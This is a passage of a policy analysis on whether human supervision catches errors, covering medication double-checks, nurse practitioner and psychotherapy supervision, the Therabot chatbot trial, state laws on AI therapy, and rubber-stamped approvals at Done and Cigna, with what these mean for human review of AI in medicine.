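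For low-risk drugs, where double-checking was optional, double-checked doses did have fewer errors, with 29 per 100 doses compared with 37 per 100 for doses that weren't double-checked. Nurses may have asked for a check when they were unsure, which is when it is most useful. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. Only three were of good quality, and only one of those found a significant benefit. None of the 13 looked at whether double-checking reduced harm. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit that promotes double checks for selected drugs, agreed that good studies were scarce. But in *Published Review of Independent Double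 Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, ISMP argues that hospitals should keep using double checks judiciously.

Westbrook is a co-author of the Koyama review and is now campaigning to end mandatory double-checking, so she isn't neutral. Her evidence against double-checking as hospitals do it in practice is strong, but her evidence against doing it properly is weaker, since an independent second check cut missed errors by about a third in her own trial. The nurses in the trial said that such checks weren't feasible on a busy ward, and they may well be right. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles.

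### What makes a check work

The best-supported condition for catching errors is an independent check, in which the reviewer reaches her own answer before she sees the supervisee's. This takes a lot of time because she has to repeat much of the work, and busy people drop this step first. In the opioid exercise, staff performed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list.

The reviewer also needs the raw evidence. A radiologist has the scan, so she can notice a fracture the resident never mentioned. A physician who reads only a resident's summary can check whether the plan follows from the summary, but not whether the summary is true. The physicians reviewing Doctronic's renewals in Utah could be in this position if all they see is what the AI collected.

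Specific instructions help more than general ones. When researchers added a step to the chemotherapy checklist telling nurses to check the patient's identification, detection of identification errors rose by 65 percentage points, even though nurses presumably already knew they should give drugs to the right patient. For the reviewer of an AI prescription, "check the kidney result from the last six months" would probably work better than "confirm that this is appropriate".

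Catching an error helps only if the supervisor catches it in time to act. An attending in the operating room can stop the resident immediately, while one who re-reads a scan at 8 a.m. can call the patient back. That is fine for a hairline fracture but may be too late for a bleed in the brain.

Quick feedback is harder to assess. A resident who learns in the morning what she missed overnight will plausibly do better the next night, and the resuscitation studies show that teams improve when somebody reviews their performance with them. But the supervisor also needs feedback and rarely gets it. Nobody re-reads the scan after the attending, so she learns of her own misses only if the patient comes back.

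Finally, people are worse at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Westbrook's trial had more than one planted error for every two doses, so the nurses had plenty of practice. A physician reviewing a good supervisee sees few errors, so her catch rate is likely to be lower than in any of the simulations, and it may fall further as the supervisee improves.

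### Taking the supervisor away

One way to test whether supervision prevents harm is to see whether harm increases when it is removed. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) studied a US unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Medication errors, length of stay and deaths didn't rise in the study, which covered 4,417 children over 40 months.

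However, the error count came from incidents that staff reported, and the second nurse is one of the people who would notice and report them. Removing her could reduce reports even if errors increased. The figures for deaths don't have this problem, but few medication errors are fatal, so deaths are a very insensitive measure of errors.

The largest experiments are the state laws on nurse practitioners (NPs). A review by Yang and colleagues (2021) found no loss of quality in states where NPs can practice independently. *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes* (Traczynski and Udalova, 2018) used differences in when states changed their laws to study the effects. After a state let NPs practice and prescribe without physician oversight, people had more routine checkups. Patients with conditions that good primary care can usually control, such as asthma,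 made fewer emergency visits.

These benefits are real and a strong argument for the laws, but they aren't a clean test of whether physicians had been catching NPs' errors, because dropping the rule both removed whatever checking took place and made care easier to get. If more people saw a clinician and a slightly larger share of them got a wrong diagnosis, the average patient could still end up better off, and the extra errors wouldn't show up in the totals.

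Chan and Chen reached a much less favorable result in *The Productivity of Professions*, first released in 2022. They studied 44 emergency departments run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had allowed NPs to practice without physician supervision. Because sicker patients might tend to see physicians, which would bias a simple comparison, they relied on chance differences in how many NPs were on duty when patients arrived. Patients who arrived when more NPs were working were more likely to see one. On average, NPs kept patients 11% longer than physicians did, and their patients had 20% more preventable hospitalizations over the next 30 days. The gap was wider for complex patients.

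But the performance of the two professions overlapped a great deal. A randomly chosen NP performed better than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time.

Diagnosing an emergency patient is harder than managing someone's known diabetes, so both sets of findings could easily be right. Chan and Chen also compared NPs with physicians, not with supervised NPs. Their results show that there was something for a supervisor to catch, but not that a supervisor would have caught it.

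Physician associates in Britain are meant to work under a doctor. After several deaths and a bitter dispute within the profession, the government asked Gillian Leng to review their role. The Leng Review, published in July 2025, found the research on their safety limited, mostly poor in quality, and inconclusive. It recommended that associates stop seeing patients who don't yet have a diagnosis, except under clear national protocols. It also recommended a named supervising doctor for each associate, and proper training and time for the doctors who supervise. The last recommendation suggests that doctors did not already have enough time to supervise.

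### Two meanings of "no harm"

If a study finds no harm after a state or hospital lifts a supervision rule, there are at least two possible explanations. The supervisees may have made few errors, or the supervisors may have caught few errors even before the rule was lifted.

The number of extra errors that reach patients when review stops is simply

decisions × error rate × catch rate

so it will be small if *either* rate is small. Take two invented clinics, each writing 10,000 prescriptions:

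| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 400 |
| Errors the supervisor catches | 16 (80%) | 16 (4%) |
| Errors reaching patients with supervision | 4 | 384 |
| Errors reaching patients without it | 20 | 400 |

In both clinics, ending supervision lets through 16 more errors. If one error in 50 does serious harm, each clinic would expect fewer than one extra serious injury, and a study of either would report that lifting the rule was safe. The studies would agree even though Clinic A had excellent clinicians and a conscientious supervisor, while Clinic B had a serious problem that its supervisor was doing almost nothing about.

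A researcher could tell the clinics apart by their total number of errors, which is 400 in one and 20 in the other. The evidence suggests that NPs in primary care are more like Clinic A. Studies have generally found NPs' results to be similar to physicians', which they couldn't be if NPs were making hundreds of errors that physicians wouldn't. The emergency department study is a reason not to assume the same for patients who are harder to treat.

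But good results from NPs don't show that their supervisors are effective, because a clinic can have few errors even with a useless supervisor. Some state rules require so little of supervisors that this seems quite likely. In Texas, for example, the physician and the PA decide between themselves how many charts to review.

If removing oversight of nurse practitioners was harmless because the oversight was nominal, then a law that puts AI systems under "the same supervision as a nurse practitioner" would add very little protection.

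The trials that found no benefit from adding supervision are similarly ambiguous. The attendings on ward rounds may have had few errors to catch, or may have missed the ones that occurred. Residents may also have phoned them about the worst problems even without the added supervision. The surgical studies are more favorable to supervision because a supervisor at the operating table can see an error and act on it immediately.

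### The number nobody collects

Data on the share of errors that checkers catch come mostly from nurses and pharmacists checking individual drugs. There seems to be no reliable figure for attendings reviewing residents' treatment plans or physicians countersigning physician assistants' charts, which are the relationships lawmakers want to copy for AI.

How often supervisors catch errors is hard to measure, partly because errors can be hard to define. A technician who puts the wrong tablet in the drawer has clearly made an error, but experts could disagree about whether a PA made one by starting a patient on one blood pressure drug when many physicians would have chosen another. Studies of clinical judgment therefore need several reviewers and a way to settle disputes, which makes them slow and expensive.

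For clear-cut errors, such as a dangerous drug combination or a missed lab result, the study would take fairly little time. Suppose a second physician re-reads 1,000 of a PA's charts without seeing the supervisor's review, and finds a serious error in 50 of them. If the supervisor caught 30 of the 50, her catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. At three minutes a chart, the second reading takes 50 hours, little more than a week of one physician's time. The second physician would also miss some errors, probably many of the same ones the supervisor missed, so the supervisor's true catch rate would be lower than 60%. Even so, the hospital would learn more about its supervisors from this study than from decades of research on supervision.

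## Psychotherapy supervision and AI therapy tools

A second physician can reread a physician assistant's charts and find what the supervisor missed. Psychotherapy often leaves no comparable record because the treatment is a private conversation. An AI therapist would leave a complete transcript, which would solve this problem but create others.

### How an associate works under supervision

In California, an associate marriage and family therapist must complete 3,000 hours of supervised experience over at least 104 weeks to get a license. Each week she needs one hour of individual supervision or two hours of group supervision, and double that if she spends more than ten hours with clients. Texas also requires 3,000 hours from associate counselors, half of them with clients, but only four hours of supervision a month. For an associate who sees 20 clients a week, that is six minutes of supervision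 per session in California and a little under three in Texas.

Associates and supervisors spend most of this time on case discussion. The associate chooses which clients to discuss and describes what happened, and the two plan what to do next. A supervisor can also listen to recordings or watch live through a one-way mirror or video link. Both methods show her the actual session, but reviewing an hour of therapy takes an hour. California counts both as part of supervision if the client consents in writing, and lets the supervisor decide whether to use them.

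The supervisor is also a gatekeeper who evaluates the associate and signs off on the hours, and ethics codes prohibit supervisors from endorsing anyone they consider unfit to practice. An associate is therefore supposed to report her mistakes to someone who can keep her from getting a license.

### What supervisees leave out

Supervisees don't tell their supervisors everything. Ladany, Hill and colleagues (1996), in *Nature, Extent, and Importance of What Psychotherapy Trainees Do Not Disclose to Their Supervisors*, surveyed 108 therapists in training. About 97% had withheld something, with an average of eight things each. The most common subject was a negative reaction to the supervisor, which 90% had withheld. That's probably harmless to clients in most cases, but 44% had withheld clinical mistakes, which is more worrying. Trainees often told a friend or fellow trainee instead.

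The 97% figure includes anyone who ever held back anything, however trivial. The survey doesn't measure how serious the mistakes were or whether any client suffered. It also can't include mistakes that trainees never noticed, which a supervisor who relies on the trainee's account won't hear about either.

In 1981, Muslin and colleagues compared videotaped sessions with what psychiatric trainees told their supervisors. More than half of the important issues on the tapes never came up in supervision. Some omissions are unavoidable, since nobody can repeat a whole session in a few minutes, but they leave the supervisor working from a heavily edited account.

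### Whether clients do better

The best evidence that supervision helps clients is a trial by Bambling, King and colleagues (2006), *Clinical Supervision*. They randomly assigned 127 clients with major depression to 127 therapists, some supervised and some not, for eight sessions. The supervision focused on the working alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals. Clients of supervised therapists rated the alliance higher, had fewer symptoms at the end and were more likely to stay in treatment.

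The alliance was already better at the first therapy session, when the supervised therapists had received only one session of supervision. That session trained them briefly in the approach and prepared them for the particular client. The trial can't separate the effect of this preparation from that of the eight supervision sessions that followed. The researchers also warned that their own belief in the method might have inflated the results. The trial is decent evidence for preparing and supporting a therapist, but it didn't measure whether supervisors catch errors.

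Rousmaniere, Swift and colleagues (2016) found less encouraging results in *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice*, where differences between supervisors explained less than 1% of the variation in how much clients improved. They used five years of records from a nonprofit mental health center, covering 6,521 clients, 175 trainee therapists and 23 supervisors. A much smaller study by Callahan and colleagues in 2009 had put the figure at around 16%, but that estimate was very uncertain because the study included only nine supervisors.

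The newer figure measures how much differences between supervisors explain client outcomes, so it doesn't prove that supervision is useless. Those differences would explain nothing if all 23 supervisors were equally helpful or equally useless. Every trainee in the study had a supervisor, so the data can't show what would have happened without one. They do suggest that replacing an average supervisor with a supposedly excellent one wouldn't do much for clients at that center.

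Keum and Wang's 2021 meta-analysis, *Supervision and Psychotherapy Process and Outcome*, found a positive but modest relationship between supervision and how therapy went. It included few studies, and many of them measured only associations, so better therapists may simply have had better relationships with their supervisors. Alfonsson and colleagues found only five studies that met their criteria when they reviewed supervision in cognitive behavioral therapy in 2018.

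Supervision probably helps clients somewhat, mostly by making the therapist better prepared. For an AI system, the equivalent preparation is the developer's work on training and instructions before any client uses it. The evidence for catching a bad session afterwards is weaker, but this is what most people have in mind when they propose that a therapist supervise a chatbot.

### The Therabot trial

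Therabot is a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. In the trial, 106 participants got the chatbot and used it for more than six hours each on average, while the others went on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores among participants with depression had fallen by about six points on a 27-point scale in the chatbot group and by under three points in the waiting-list group.

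Researchers and clinicians read Therabot's messages after it sent them. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct inappropriate Therabot messages, such as medical advice. The app could also detect signs of a crisis and show the user a way to reach emergency services.

So the trial shows that a *monitored* chatbot beat a waiting list. No group used Therabot without monitoring, so we can't tell how much the monitoring contributed. Staff made only thirteen corrections among 106 people. They may have been very good at catching bad advice, but the trial didn't measure how much of it they caught. They also read the messages afterwards, so users had already seen the bad advice before anyone corrected it.

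### Complete transcripts, and who reads them

Therabot's staff had a full transcript of every session, which an associate's supervisor rarely gets. A chatbot can't omit an embarrassing exchange if the supervisor reads the transcript rather than a summary the chatbot wrote.

A transcript still contains only what the client chose to type. In Blanchard and Farber's 2016 survey of 547 therapy clients, nearly a third said they had hidden or played down suicidal thoughts. A therapist in the room might notice that a client looks exhausted or has stopped washing, but someone reading a text chat has no such clues.

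The bigger problem is volume. If a chatbot has 100,000 users who each send ten messages a day and get ten replies, there are two million messages to read each day. At five seconds each, that would take almost 2,800 hours, or about 350 people working eight-hour shifts. Reading every message was practical for 106 trial participants but would be very expensive for a popular app.

Crises are less frequent but far more urgent. A psychiatric refill like Legion Health's in Utah can wait until a clinician approves it, but a chatbot has to answer within seconds, often in the middle of the night, and a suicidal user may need a person within minutes. The Therabot trial had 15 safety contacts among 106 people over eight weeks, a rate that would correspond to about 250 a day among 100,000 users. The true rate for a commercial product could be higher, because the trial excluded people with active suicidal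 thoughts, or lower, because everyone in the trial had significant symptoms.

If contacts arrive at random around the clock and each takes half an hour, five or six staff would be busy at any moment on average. Six on duty would be too few, because by the standard call-center formula about 70% of users in crisis would have to wait for someone to become free. With ten on duty, about 5% would have to wait. Keeping ten posts filled day and night takes roughly 42 full-time staff, or one for every 2,400 users, which a company of that size could plausibly afford.

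So responding to crises looks affordable, but reading every message does not. Software could scan the messages and alert staff to the dangerous ones, but the supervisor would again see only a selection, this time chosen by software. If the classifier misses an indirect reference to suicide, the supervisor is as uninformed as when an associate doesn't mention it. Unlike an unrecorded therapy session, though, the missed conversation is still on file, so staff could find it by sampling conversations that raised no alert.

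Gatekeeping doesn't carry over well either. A supervisor who refuses to endorse an associate can keep her away from future clients. A therapist who decides a chatbot is unsafe can stop using it with her own clients, but the company can keep offering it to everyone else unless a regulator steps in.

### What the states allow

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026. There is no federal statute on AI therapy, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026). *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, though "ban" overstates what several of them do, as the table shows. Utah isn't on the list because it openly permits these chatbots.

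| State | In force | Ban, permit or supervise? | What the licensed therapist must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Permits, with disclosure | No duty for individual therapists |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Bans | Keep AI out of direct care and check AI-generated billing and session records |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Bans AI from talking therapeutically with clients | Approve any AI-drafted treatment plan and take full responsibility for the AI's output |
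| Vermont | June 2026 | Requires supervision | Review and approve "any mental health services" |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Requires supervision | Have an established relationship with the client and provide "reasonable therapeutic oversight" |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Bans only certain advertising | Nothing |
| Maine | July 2026 | Bans AI from talking therapeutically with clients | Much the same as in Illinois |
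| Colorado | August 2026 | Requires live supervision | Take part in the conversation as it happens and approve any treatment plan |

**Illinois, Nevada and Maine.** The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and similar support, but they need the client's written consent to use it with a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, even under close supervision, although they can supervise a human associate who does so. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

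The Illinois act also bars therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". This could rule out one of the more useful uses of AI in supervision, scanning transcripts for signs that a client is becoming suicidal. The legislators may have been thinking of software that claims to read facial expressions, but the act makes no exception for safety.

Nevada is stricter with clinicians. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars them from using AI in care given directly to a patient, and the ban explicitly covers people who counsel clients as part of their training. Companies face penalties of up to $15,000 if they offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The ban on companies probably doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots, provided the company doesn't present them as able to give such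 care. When someone in Nevada tells one of these chatbots about his depression, no therapist supervises the conversation, and the law doesn't require one to.

Maine's governor signed a similar law in April, *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick, the law makes the therapist fully responsible for everything the AI does in its support role and includes an exception for approved research.

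The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026) lets AI take part in therapy only if the therapist, the client and the AI are all interacting in real time. Its definition of "synchronous" excludes reading the conversation afterwards. This is much closer supervision than a human associate gets, since she can see clients alone all week and discuss each one with a supervisor for a few minutes. The requirement also removes most of the reason for using a therapy chatbot, because every hour of AI therapy would take an hour of a therapist's time.

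The exemptions are broad, however. The restrictions don't apply to tools for journaling, coaching, "therapeutic homework" and safety planning, if the tool doesn't diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly discloses that it can't replace clinical care. Therapists typically write safety plans with clients at risk of suicide, so Colorado has exempted one of the riskiest tasks on the list. For companies, the act mainly limits what they may claim. A chatbot can't describe itself as providing psychotherapy or imply that its output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's.

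The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) copies much of the Illinois law's text, but Moen's claim that Rhode Island copied the structure almost word for word misses an important change. The act bars AI from therapeutic communication "without an established relationship" between the therapist and the client. If that relationship exists, the AI apparently may talk to the client while the therapist provides oversight. The act is unclear on this point, because elsewhere it defines permitted AI use as support tasks that involve no therapeutic communication. The therapist remains responsible for clinical judgment, but not for the vendor's design or the AI's outputs, and can't let the AI decide on a treatment plan.

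The act doesn't define "reasonable therapeutic oversight". It also makes therapists responsible for monitoring the safety of clients who mention that they use AI software on their own initiative. Grady, LaMaster and Hopkins (2026), in *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare*, expect this duty to be hard to carry out because the act doesn't explain what counts as adequate monitoring. Therapists normally can't see a client's private chats, so they would again rely on someone's account of a conversation.

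The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires a professional to review and approve any mental health services delivered with AI tools. It doesn't specify whether the professional must approve each message, each session or the treatment as a whole, or whether they must do so in advance. A state advisory council must report by January 15, 2027 on how professionals use AI, which may lead to a clearer requirement.

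The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Illinois. A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user's first use, when the user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. The company can't sell users' data or use what they type to target advertisements, except advertisements for the chatbot itself.

The law addresses supervision through an optional legal defense. A company accused of practicing without a license can defend itself by showing that it filed a safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and review, how the company tests that the chatbot poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist would, and how it responds "in real time" to acute danger. These requirements are sensible and focus on preparation, where the human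 evidence is strongest. But they don't require a therapist to read any conversations, and an automatic message with a hotline number might well satisfy the real-time requirement.

Some states have weaker laws. Tennessee only prohibits advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Nebraska's law, enacted in April, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bars them from claiming to be designed for professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*.

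California's Senate Bill 903 would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice, according to *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026). The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, told Ibarra that AI could support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy (*As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*, 2026). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

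Rhode Island's version is the closest to ordinary clinical supervision. Its requirement of an existing relationship also helps by tying the chatbot to one therapist's caseload. If 30 clients each exchange 20 messages a day with the AI, the therapist has 600 messages to read, which takes 50 minutes at five seconds each. She could do that, but she would probably need to be paid for the time. However, the act doesn't require her to read any particular share of the messages, and it sets no deadline for responding to a crisis, so a client who writes at 2 a.m. that he wants to die might have to wait until she opens the log in the morning.

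## Approval without review

A therapist who has 600 chatbot messages to read, and is not paid to read them, may approve the day's log without examining it. This is called rubber-stamping, and it is often a sensible response to the terms of the job.

Automation bias is a different failure, in which the reviewer reads the case but gives the machine's answer too much weight. Rubber-stamping and automation bias can look identical in an approval log, but they need different remedies. Paying for more review time might persuade a rubber-stamper to open the file, but it would do much less for a physician who already reads every file and believes what the AI wrote there.

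### Why reviewers stop reading

Suppose a company pays a physician $5 for every prescription she signs. She earns $100 an hour if she spends three minutes on each, and $1,800 if she spends ten seconds. A flat monthly fee also gives her a reason to hurry, because every chart she reads lowers her hourly pay.

A long queue also discourages reading, and so does a lack of evidence, because a reviewer who can see only the AI's summary won't find much by reading it carefully. Approving takes one click, while objecting may require her to write down her reasons, phone the patient and argue with the company. If she approves something by mistake, she will probably never find out.

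Some invented numbers show how these pressures add up. Reading a chart takes three minutes, or $7.50 of the physician's time. The supervisee makes an error in 2% of cases, and the physician catches 80% of errors when she reads. Only one missed error in 100 ever comes back to her, and it then costs her $20,000. Reading one chart therefore saves her

0.02 × 0.8 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $3.20

which is less than the $7.50 it costs her. If the average error does $2,000 of harm to a patient, the same reading prevents $32 of harm, so it is well worth doing for everyone except her. A better supervisee weakens her incentive further. At an error rate of 0.5%, her own saving falls to 80 cents. Plenty of physicians would read the chart anyway because they care about the patient, but they would be doing it at their own expense.

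### Physicians paid to sign agreements

In many states, a nurse practitioner (NP) can't work without a physician's signature on a collaborative agreement, so physicians can charge for signing. *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements* (Martin and Alexander, 2019) surveyed 8,701 advanced practice nurses, most of them NPs, in 29 states that restricted their practice. About a fifth said that they or their employer paid the physician a fee. Nurses who paid out of their own pockets to maintain an agreement paid a median of $500 a month, and one paid $4,167.

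Careful review takes time, so a fee alone isn't a sign of bad supervision. But physicians who were further away were more likely to charge one. Roughly a third of nurses reported a fee when the physician worked at another site, compared with about 13% when the physician worked in the same office. This is partly because practices run by nurses often have to find an outside physician, but the gap remained after Martin and Alexander adjusted for the type of practice.

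Only 57% of the nurses said that the physician reviewed their records, and half spoke to the physician in person at least once a month. However, 94% had discussed at least one patient with a member of their physician team in the past month, so most could get a physician's advice. That is valuable, but a nurse can ask only about problems she has noticed, and review is supposed to catch the ones she hasn't.

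A newer survey of 1,486 NPs in North Carolina, which requires physician supervision, found even less contact. According to JUCM's *NPs Have Little Interaction With Supervising Physicians*, 45% said the physician had never reviewed their notes or care plans, and 35% said the physician had not visited their practice site in the previous six months. Two NPs ran the survey and presented it at their profession's annual meeting. Martin and Alexander's survey came from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, and their article calls the restrictions unnecessary. Both groups have a stake in this dispute, though so many nurses seem unlikely to misreport whether anyone reads their notes.

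Agencies now match NPs with physicians for a fee. Vitaglione (2025) reports that many large health systems in North Carolina bar their physicians from supervising anyone outside the system, which leaves independent NPs with fewer physicians to ask. Agencies such as Collaborating Docs advertise on Facebook and YouTube with pitches like "Ready to turn your side hustle into a success story?" DirectShifts' *NP Collaborative Practice Agreements*, a vendor's guide for employers, recommends a flat monthly fee regardless of patient volume or hours worked, and gives the usual range as $1,000 to $1,800 in states with career-long supervision. At $1,200 a month, a physician earns $150 an hour for eight hours of chart review, or $7,200 an hour for ten minutes.

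The American Medical Association reports more favorable results. In its survey of more than 500 NPs, 95% worked on a physician-led team, and 88% of those were satisfied. But the 95% includes anyone who has a written agreement with a physician, so an NP whose physician never opens a chart would count, and she might be very satisfied with that arrangement.

Ideally, physicians would at least concentrate their reviews on the least experienced nurse practitioners (NPs). *An Assessment of Physician Supervision of Nurse Practitioners* (Rudner and Kung, 2017) found that physicians in Florida did so on average. However, some NPs with no experience had no physician oversight, while some with more than 20 years' experience had a lot.

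Supervisors may also skip review when they aren't paid a fee. *Physician fined $25K for supervising NP who called herself ‘doctor’*, from Becker's ASC, describes a physician who lived in Massachusetts and supervised an NP in California without pay. Investigators alleged that the physician never reviewed the NP's patient records, though the physician said she was available for questions. According to The Hospitalist, physicians with hospital jobs usually get no extra pay for supervising and may get no extra time.

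Insurers also pay more for visits billed under a physician's name. Medicare pays 85% of the physician rate when an NP or a physician assistant (PA) bills it directly for a visit, as Auerbach, Neprash and colleagues explain in *Frequency Of Indirect Billing To Medicare For Nurse Practitioner And Physician Assistant*. If the practice bills the same visit under the supervising physician, it can collect the full rate, which is $15 more on a $100 visit. Medicare's condition is that the physician is available nearby, so the practice gets the extra $15 whether or not she reads the note.

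A physician can easily countersign charts after the fact without reading them. In Pennsylvania, a physician with six new PAs and 120 records to sign each day can meet the state's ten-day deadline either by reading each record or by signing the whole week's records unread on Friday.

### Done's 30-second refills

Done Global was a California telehealth company that sold subscription treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In November 2025, a federal jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of illegally distributing the stimulant Adderall and conspiring to defraud insurers. In July 2026, a judge sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two.

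*Digital Health Company Founder/CEO & Clinical President Sentenced in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2026), from the Drug Enforcement Administration, describes how the digital health company Done obtained prescriptions without clinical review. Done paid up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed a prescription every 30 seconds, and it fired or refused to hire clinicians who didn't comply. After the first diagnosis, software generated a message that the patient wanted a refill, and a clinician signed it. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and clinicians kept authorizing refills for some who had died. Brody, the clinical president, prescribed for 6,559 patients without evaluating them or opening their records.

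He and Brody wanted the unnecessary prescriptions, so the case provides little evidence of how often reviewers at honest companies approve things without reading them. But Done's refill process was uncomfortably close to what a simple sign-off rule for AI would require, in which software prepares the prescription and a licensed clinician approves it. Doctronic's pilot in Utah avoids some of the danger because its AI can't renew controlled substances like Adderall and has to ask the patient about side effects and other medicines.

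### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Reviewers can also rubber-stamp a refusal. The health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check claims for certain tests and treatments. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a physician who works for Cigna, to sign the denial.

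In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director signed 121,000 of the denials. Reviewing those claims for three minutes each would have taken about three years of full-time work.

Former employees described most of the conditions that encourage rubber-stamping. The doctors saw no patient records. Each month, Cigna sent them a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. Reviewing a claim in the usual way and denying it could cost a few hundred dollars, often as much as the test itself. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few mistakes were likely to be challenged.

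Cigna disputes much of this. Cigna (2023) says the review takes place after treatment, covers about 50 low-cost procedures and leads to denials of less than 1% of its claims. In a longer reply, Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx and its medical directors have no incentive to deny the rest. In Becker's Payer's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says a physician reviews mismatched claims one by one, in groups of no more than 50. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they sign.

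The argument is about the 6% of claims that needed a doctor's review, since no doctor needed to look at the other 94%. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Even at 1.2 seconds each, a batch of 50 would take one minute, which is long enough to notice a strange code but not to consult 50 coverage policies.

Cigna has a reasonable argument that most of these claims need little judgment. If its policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a mismatch may be enough to deny the claim. But then the doctor's signature adds almost nothing, and a doctor judging the other claims needs the patient's file. Nick van Terheyden, for example, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An independent physician then read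 his medical record and overturned the denial. One case can't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and ProPublica gives no estimate.

Cigna had previously paid claims for some procedures without review, which benefited patients. It paid every claim for a test for nerve damage this way until 2014, when it added the test to the PxDx list and began approving rejections without examination instead. Its staff estimated that PxDx would reject more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save $2.4 million.

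Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. But it let some of them pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to them. Cigna's policies stated that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the court held that an algorithm can't make that decision even if "a medical director pushes the button". The court was ruling on whether the patients' allegations, if true, were enough for the case to proceed, so no court has yet found that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

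The case is scheduled for trial on November 30, 2027. By August 2026, the two sides had mostly finished exchanging documents, including nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run from October 2026 to March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

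### Why agreement rates can't reveal it

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong. One reviewer overrules exactly those 20. Another catches 10 of them and overrules 10 sound decisions. Both agree with the AI 98% of the time, though the second misses half the errors.

In general,

agreement rate = 1 − [*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*]

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the reviewer's catch rate and *f* is the share of sound decisions that she wrongly overrules. The approval log gives the agreement rate, but all three quantities on the right are unknown. With an error rate of 2%, an agreement rate of 98% is compatible with any catch rate from zero to 100%.

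The formula does set an upper limit on the errors caught, because a reviewer can't catch more errors than the number of decisions she overrules. If other evidence shows that the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who agrees with it 98% of the time has caught at most a fifth of its errors, so her high agreement is a bad sign. The 97% agreement reported from Doctronic's pilot can't be interpreted without knowing how many of the renewals were wrong.

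Agreement rates become even less useful as the AI improves. If two decisions in 1,000 are wrong, a perfect reviewer agrees with 998 and a rubber-stamper agrees with all 1,000. A company would have to notice that difference of two, and the rubber-stamper could hide it by sending back a couple of decisions at random.

### Time logs, comparisons and second reviews

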